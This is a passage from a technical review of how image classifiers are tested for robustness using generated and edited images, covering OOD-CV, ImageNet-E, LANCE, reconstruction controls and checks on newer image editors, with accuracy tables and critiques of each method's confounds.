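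The researchers think the photographs are harder because they contain difficulties besides the weather, such as noise, poor quality and objects partly out of view, and they show examples. Zhao and colleagues removed photographs with several changes, but they were looking for unusual shapes, poses, textures and surroundings, so a blurred or partly hidden bus could have stayed in.

*OOD-CV-v2* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2023), a later study that extended the dataset and tested combinations of changes, supports the idea that small additional difficulties can matter a lot. A ResNet-50 scored 83.9% on ordinary photographs, 71.5% in bad weather and 76.1% with unusual poses. It scored 51.4% when bad weather and an unusual pose were combined, compared with the roughly 64% expected if the two losses simply added up.

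A rival explanation is that the generated objects are more typical than the photographed ones. In the original OOD-CV study, a ResNet-50 correctly classified 85.2% of the ordinary photographs, which had no unusual weather. Dünkel and colleagues' network correctly classified about 95% of the generated images with light snow, rain or fog. The ten-point difference is approximate because the two studies trained their networks separately. But neither bad weather nor other difficulties found only in the weather photographs can explain it, and it makes up more than a third of the 27 points between 95% and 68.4%.

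Stable Diffusion apparently makes both the object and the weather unusually easy to recognize. CLIP identified the weather in close to 100% of the generated images, but it couldn't assign 129 of the 500 photographs to snow, rain or fog.

Both explanations can be true, and they overlap because ordinary photographs also include noisy pictures of small objects. Testing the same network on ordinary OOD-CV photographs and on generated images at scale 0 would partly separate them. Subtracting the difference, or base gap, would make the comparison between real and generated weather fairer. People would also have to match the images by how heavy the snow looks, since nobody knows which scale corresponds to the snow in the photographs.

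### Which classifiers lost the least

Dünkel and colleagues tested more than 40 classifiers. Their summary score measures a classifier's loss of accuracy relative to AlexNet's, so lower is better. The table shows the five classifiers they used to compare architectures, all trained on the same ImageNet photographs and roughly similar in size.

| Classifier | Base images | Scale 2.5 | Summary score |
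|---|---|---|---|
| VMamba | 91% | 80% | 0.574 |
| DeiT3-B | 91% | 79% | 0.610 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 93% | 79% | 0.686 |
| ResNet-152 | 89% | 73% | 0.790 |
| ViT-B/16 | 87% | 69% | 0.926 |

VMamba, a recent state-space model, ranks first, but its lead over DeiT3, a transformer trained with a modern method, is small. DeiT3 and ConvNeXt are equally accurate at the strongest scale. ConvNeXt scores worse mainly because it is two points more accurate on the base images, so its accuracy falls further. When the researchers corrected for differences in ordinary accuracy, ConvNeXt scored better than DeiT3.

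The ranking of the models also depends on the type of shift and its strength. With painting style, ViT does better than the other models at a low scale and worse at a high one, while with cartoon style the ranking is the same at every scale. A benchmark that tested painting style at only one scale could therefore have ranked ViT above or below the others, depending on the scale chosen.

Larger classifiers generally lost less accuracy. The researchers attribute this to their higher accuracy on ordinary images and found no further benefit from size itself. They also report that self-supervised training, in which a network first learns from images without labels, helps more than training on a larger labelled dataset, but this holds for only two of the three methods they compared. The third, MAE, scored 0.732, slightly worse than the 0.722 for the larger dataset (lower is better).

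The best of the three, DINOv1, has a score of 0.636 in the main paper and 0.676 in the supplement. With 0.676, it would fall just behind another self-supervised method, MoCo v3, at 0.669. The supplement also gives DINOv1's accuracy as 84% at both scale 2 and scale 2.5, but lists a drop of 7 points at scale 2 and 4 points at scale 2.5, so at least one of these figures must be wrong.

Versions of CLIP and DINOv2, the two networks that supply the filter's scores, have the ten best summary scores of all the classifiers in Dünkel and colleagues' supplement. Both networks learned from far more images than ImageNet contains, which could make them more robust. Their lead could also come from the filter, which kept only images that these networks could still match to the class or to the original image at every scale. Testing all the classifiers on images sorted by people, without any automatic filter,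 would show how much of the lead comes from the selection.

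## Editing real photographs instead of generating new ones

The adapters in CNS-Bench keep an image's layout while adding snow, but Stable Diffusion still generates the dog. A researcher can avoid this by changing one thing in a photograph from the source dataset. The dog then comes from an ImageNet photograph, and the unedited photograph replaces the base image. For the plates, the researcher would keep the plate and its meal and replace the table with grass.

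Some editing methods copy the object's pixels and redraw only the rest of the picture. Others redraw everything and try to keep the object the same, which allows more kinds of change but can alter the object.

### ImageNet-E

Li, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *ImageNet-E*, copied the pixels. Their method needs a mask for each photograph, which marks the pixels that belong to the object. To change the background, the program adds noise to the photograph, and a diffusion model removes it step by step. At every step, the program puts the photographed object back:

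picture = mask × photographed object + (1 − mask) × generated background

The mask is 1 on the object and 0 elsewhere. At each step, the program gives the photographed object as much noise as the background has, which helps the two blend. By the end, the noise is gone and the object looks as it did in the photograph.

The program can make the background simpler or more complex as the model generates it, measuring complexity by the total strength of the picture's frequencies. In a harsher setting, it alters the background to raise a classifier's loss. To change an object's size, position or direction, the program cuts the object out, fills the hole to match the surroundings (inpainting), and blends the resized, moved or rotated object back in.

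The researchers kept 373 animal classes, because animals more often appear in nature without messy backgrounds, and dropped classes such as stove and mortarboard. They had masks for 4,352 photographs in the animal classes and edited each photograph in 11 ways, which gave 47,872 images.

Using only animals also avoids having to decide which pixels belong to the class. A mask for "plate" might leave out the food, and a mask for "horizontal bar" would leave out the athlete. Replacing the background would then remove part of what defines the class.

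The table shows how many points of accuracy classifiers lost relative to the unedited photographs. The averages are for seven of the smaller networks tested, including ResNet-50.

| Edit | ResNet-50 | ConvNeXt-B | Average of seven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise added and removed, no other change (control) | 2.0 | 0.7 | 1.3 |
| Simpler background | 7.3 | 3.8 | 6.2 |
| More complex background | 13.4 | 4.9 | 9.2 |
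| Background that raises a classifier's loss | 29.9 | 16.5 | 27.9 |
| Background from another photograph | 13.3 | 6.0 | 11.9 |
| Object as large as will fit | 2.7 | 1.0 | 2.2 |
| Object covers 10% of the picture | 7.3 | 2.3 | 5.8 |
| Object covers 5% of the picture | 21.3 | 9.5 | 18.3 |
| Object covers 5% and moves to a random position | 26.5 | 12.4 | 22.6 |
| Object rotated at random | 25.1 | 13.0 | 18.8 |

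The researchers moved only objects they had already shrunk to 5%, because a large animal has little room to move. The position drop therefore includes the size drop, and moving the object adds only about four points on average.

The control in the first row redraws the background without pushing it in any direction. This lowers accuracy only slightly, so redrawing alone doesn't explain the larger drops in the next few rows. Simpler backgrounds also lowered accuracy, by about six points, although the researchers had expected them to make objects easier to see. Perhaps the classifiers rely on familiar surroundings, or perhaps pushing the model made the backgrounds look odd. The control can't separate these explanations because it involves no pushing. Comparing the simpler backgrounds with the more complex ones is a fairer test of complexity, since the program pushed equally hard in both directions.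 Accuracy differs between the two by three points on average, and by only one for ConvNeXt-B.

The control also doesn't cover the size edits, which involve cutting out the object and filling the hole. The edit that makes the object as large as possible uses the same steps and causes a drop of only 2.2 points, so those steps probably do little harm.

*Corner Cases* (2025), a later study of object size and position, found that a photograph's background still holds cues to the original label after inpainting has removed the object. So if a classifier labels a dog on a background from a shark photograph as "shark", it may be responding to the open sea or to traces of the shark.

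The unedited photographs are unusually easy. ResNet-50 gets 92.7% of them right, compared with 77.5% of all ImageNet validation photographs. The sensitivity to edits is not limited to animals. When the researchers edited a larger set of 10,919 photographs from 919 classes, accuracy fell by an average of 12.2 points for background changes and 22.2 points for size changes.

Training methods that help on ImageNet-C did not improve accuracy on ImageNet-D, possibly because its generated objects look unlike ImageNet's. One such method also failed to help on ImageNet-E, where unfamiliar objects can't be the reason because the animals come from the original photographs. A ResNet-50 trained on pictures in altered artistic styles lost 17.0 points on average on ImageNet-E, compared with 15.7 for an ordinary ResNet-50, although it does better on ImageNet-C.

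### LANCE

Masks and geometry can't turn a husky into a schnauzer or a photograph into a painting. Prabhu, Yenamandra and colleagues (2023), in *LANCE*, made such changes by editing a caption and then redrawing the whole photograph to match:

1. A captioning model, BLIP-2, describes the photograph.
2. A language model changes one thing in the caption, which can be the subject, another object, the background, an adjective or the medium. The researchers trained it on about 600 examples written by GPT-3.5.
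3. The program discards the new caption if the edited words are too close in meaning to the class name, since the edit might then change the class. It also discards edits that barely change the meaning.
4. The program runs Stable Diffusion's denoising backwards to find noise from which the generator could redraw the photograph.
5. Stable Diffusion removes this noise again, guided by the new caption. It reuses some of the original picture's attention maps, which record how parts of the picture relate to one another and to the words. This helps preserve the layout.
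6. The program keeps the result only if the change in the image matches the change in the caption, according to CLIP, and the image fits the new caption better than the old one.

Step 4 needs a correction because a high guidance scale exaggerates small errors, and the redrawn picture drifts away from the photograph. For its prediction without the prompt, Stable Diffusion actually uses an empty prompt. The correction, called null-text inversion, adjusts the embedding of this empty prompt at each step k to minimize

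‖z_(k−1) − S(ẑ_k, ∅_k, c)‖²

Here z_(k−1) is the picture the program recorded at this point while running backwards, ẑ_k is the current noisy picture, c is the original caption, ∅_k is the empty prompt's embedding, and S is the result of one guided denoising step. As in Textual Inversion, the generator stays frozen.

Prabhu and colleagues started with 750 validation photographs from 15 classes, such as "dog sled", "seat belt" and "sunglasses", that ImageNet classifiers tend to recognize from context. After filtering, they had 781 edited images.

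| Test images | ResNet-50 | ViT-B | ConvNeXt | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original photographs | 79.86% | 85.42% | 85.42% | 56.25% |
| Reconstructions with the original caption | 79.86% | 85.42% | 85.24% | 55.90% |
| One random word of the caption changed | 78.81% | 81.91% | 85.79% | 50.13% |
| LANCE's edits | 74.01% | 79.00% | 81.18% | 48.27% |

LANCE's edits lowered accuracy by 4.2 to 8.0 points. The classes are difficult, so the drops may be larger than they would be for ImageNet as a whole.

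### Why an unedited reconstruction is useful

A reconstruction goes through steps 4 and 5 with its original caption, so Stable Diffusion redraws the photograph without any requested change. This makes it possible to split the fall in accuracy in two:

real accuracy − edited accuracy = (real accuracy − reconstructed accuracy) + (reconstructed accuracy − edited accuracy)

This resembles the split into base gap and shift drop, but the first bracketed term now compares two versions of the same picture. A different choice of subtypes therefore can't contribute to it, and it mostly measures the harm done by redrawing.

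In LANCE, reconstruction does almost no harm to accuracy. The reported percentages fit a set of 576 photographs, which would mean that ConvNeXt classified one fewer correctly after reconstruction and CLIP two fewer. The general look of Stable Diffusion's images therefore explains almost none of the drop.

Even if accuracy stays the same after reconstruction, the classifier may get different pictures wrong. Reconstruction is also the easiest task for the generator, because the program tuned the empty prompt for the original caption. A new caption pulls the generator away from the recorded path, which can damage parts of the object that a reconstruction preserves.

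A stricter control would make an edit of similar size that shouldn't affect the answer. The random word changes, a rough version of this, lower CLIP's score by 6.1 points, compared with 8.0 for LANCE's edits, so most of CLIP's drop may have little to do with which words the language model chose. ResNet-50's score falls by 1.0 point with the random changes and 5.8 with LANCE's edits.

*Shift-Reliance Alignment* (2026), a study of vision-language models, includes a control edit in its measure. In one test, the misleading edit pastes onto the picture a sentence denying that an object is there, and the control edit pastes one confirming that it is. The researchers subtract the error under the control edit from the error under the misleading edit. In a separate check on two models, placebo edits shifted the answers about a tenth as much as erasing the object did.

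A control that works for one classifier may fail for another. Karl Li (2026), in *A Hard Background Pairing Transfers across Classifiers and Images*, cut objects out of photographs and pasted them onto other backgrounds. As a control, he pasted 800 objects back onto their own photographs and dropped any classifier whose number of correct answers changed by more than eight. Of the 20 classifiers, 18 passed on the first set of photographs but only 14 on a second set. For the six that failed on the second set, a benchmark of pasted objects would have mixed the effect of pasting with the effect of the background.

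LANCE's filters kept more edited images for some classes than for others, which also weakens its averages in a way that reconstruction cannot fix. The "swimming cap" class had many edited images, and they were among the hardest for all the classifiers. Accuracy on the edited set could therefore fall partly because it contains more swimming caps. Comparing each edited image with its own original would remove this effect.

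### Whether the class survived

Fifteen people rated 50 of LANCE's edited images, ten for each kind of edit. On average, they gave 4.2 out of 5 for realism, 4.5 for making only relevant changes and 3.7 for carrying out the edit. They judged the original label still plausible 95% of the time.

The remaining 5% matters because the drops are small. If 5% of the images no longer show their class and ResNet-50 fails on all of them, they account for about 4.0 points of its 5.8-point drop. It may not fail on all of them, and some of the "no" answers may have been mistakes. But with only 50 images, the true share of such images could be anywhere from about 1% to 15%, so the study can't rule out that they cause much of the drop.

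Changing the background had the largest effect on the classifiers' confidence. Background edits also scored lowest on how well the edit was carried out (3.3), sometimes because the generator changed the wrong part of the picture. The original label was still correct for 93% of them.

Some edits removed the labelled object indirectly. ImageNet has a class for a keyboard's space bar, and changing "typewriter" to "stapler" in a caption removed the space bar too. In the "miniskirt" class, changing "woman" to "middle-aged woman" also changed her clothes, confounding the change in age with a change to the labelled object.

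Other edits deliberately change something that is part of ImageNet's class definition. When the huskies pulling a sled were changed to schnauzers, a ResNet-50 no longer recognized a dog sled. Prabhu and colleagues suggest that this is because few schnauzers pull sleds in the training photographs. The dogs' breed has the same role here as the food on the plates, but the researchers know the breed changed because they requested it.

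### Telling real images from generated ones

Classifiers did equally well on LANCE's photographs and reconstructions, but another network could probably learn to tell the two apart. *Are Images Indistinguishable to Humans Also Indistinguishable to Classifiers?* shows how easily networks can distinguish real images from generated ones. In one test, researchers trained networks on 100,000 ImageNet photographs and 100,000 images from U-ViT-H/2, a diffusion model trained on ImageNet, then tested them on another 50,000 of each. ResNet-50 labelled 99.95% correctly, ConvNeXt-T 99.89% and ViT-S 98.06%. With larger images from a different generator, ConvNeXt-T scored 86.44%. When both sets came from the same generator, accuracy was about 50%, the rate expected from guessing.

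A ResNet-50 trained on only the central 16 by 16 pixels of each 256 by 256 image still scored 99.78%. A patch that small would rarely show which animal is in the picture, so the network must have relied on traces that the generator leaves almost everywhere. Fine detail alone was also enough for a high score.

Separability is therefore poor evidence that object recognition suffers. These networks were trained to find any difference between real and generated images, even one irrelevant to the object. An ImageNet classifier learned to distinguish object classes, such as kettles and teapots, and may ignore the traces altogether. Testing this requires holding the object fixed and measuring the classifier's accuracy, as the reconstruction control does.

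The reverse error is also possible. *Image Forgery Detection under Generative and Composited Background Replacement* (2026) points out that a forgery detector can seem accurate because it reacts to routine processing, such as resampling or passing a picture through a diffusion model's compressor. Pictures with their original backgrounds can also undergo this processing.

Neither ImageNet-E nor LANCE shows whether redrawing makes similar species or breeds harder to recognize. ImageNet-E includes such classes, but its control redraws only the background. The control in LANCE does redraw the object, but most of its classes are things like skis and sunglasses, which don't depend on the texture of fur or feathers. A reconstruction test on ImageNet's dog breeds would answer this question.

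### Newer image editors

Many newer image editors take a photograph and a plain instruction, such as "put the bird on a lake". They don't need masks or captions, but they may also change the bird.

*Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) compares three editors on 200 photographs from each of several datasets. InstructPix2Pix, one of the best-known instruction editors, altered the object in 75–81% of its edits. The researchers measured this by comparing pixels, so an altered bird may still belong to the same species. They also used a vision-language model to reject bad edits, but the object had changed in 39–81% of the edits the model accepted, depending on the dataset.

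Image editing sometimes fails to make the requested change. In a test on bird photographs, where inpainting was used to replace the backgrounds, the vision-language model classified 92.5% of the edits as successful, but a separate background detector found the requested background in only 53% of those accepted edits. Failed edits make a classifier look robust because it is still being tested on the original background.

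Even a small edit can damage an object. In *DLEBench* (2026), a test of edits to small objects, an editor told to make a blue dustpan red produced a large red object like a shovel and removed the broom next to it. *Diagnosing Aerial-View Object Detectors with Foundational Image Generative Models* (2026) describes a weather edit that also changed the positions and colours of vehicles, although the original images were also generated.

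Recent studies check their edits in several ways, but most of the studies concern street scenes, robots or vision-language models, and their checks were not designed for ImageNet's classes.

- *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing* (2026) uses FLUX.2 and Gemini Image as editors. A program marks the region that should change, lines up the two pictures, and requires enough change inside the region and little outside it.
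- *RoboStressBench* (2026) draws a temporary red rectangle around the object and instructs the editor to leave everything inside it alone. The researchers reuse the original annotation only if the object is still aligned with it afterwards.
- *How Many Visual Levers Drive Urban Perception?* (2026) has a vision-language model check that an edited street is the same place, that the change is plausible and in the right area, and that the picture is realistic. If an edit fails, the editor tries again, up to a limit.
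- *Scalable Evaluation of the Realism of Synthetic Environmental Augmentations in Images* (2026) adds fog, rain, snow and darkness to 40 driving photographs and has a jury of vision-language models judge their realism. People have not yet checked the jury's judgements.

The first method would work well in reverse for a benchmark about backgrounds, with little change allowed inside the object's outline. It would reject some harmless edits, since snow in the background also changes the light on a dog. A realism check protects much less against a change of class, because a realistic picture of a different breed would pass. If an editor can't make a certain change properly, each new attempt gives a bad edit another chance to pass the checker.

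None of these methods directly tests whether an object is still the same subtype. People could check this by comparing the object before and after the edit, without being told the class name. This is easier than judging a generated image, because the checker has the original and can see that a fox has changed without knowing what a kit fox looks like.

Editing also doesn't correct labelling errors in the source photographs, so a mislabelled photograph of a fox is still mislabelled after the editor adds snow. The number of source photographs is another limit. A hundred edits of one photograph can test a hundred backgrounds, but the animal and its pose stay the same, so the edits give little evidence about how the classifier would handle other animals of the same kind.
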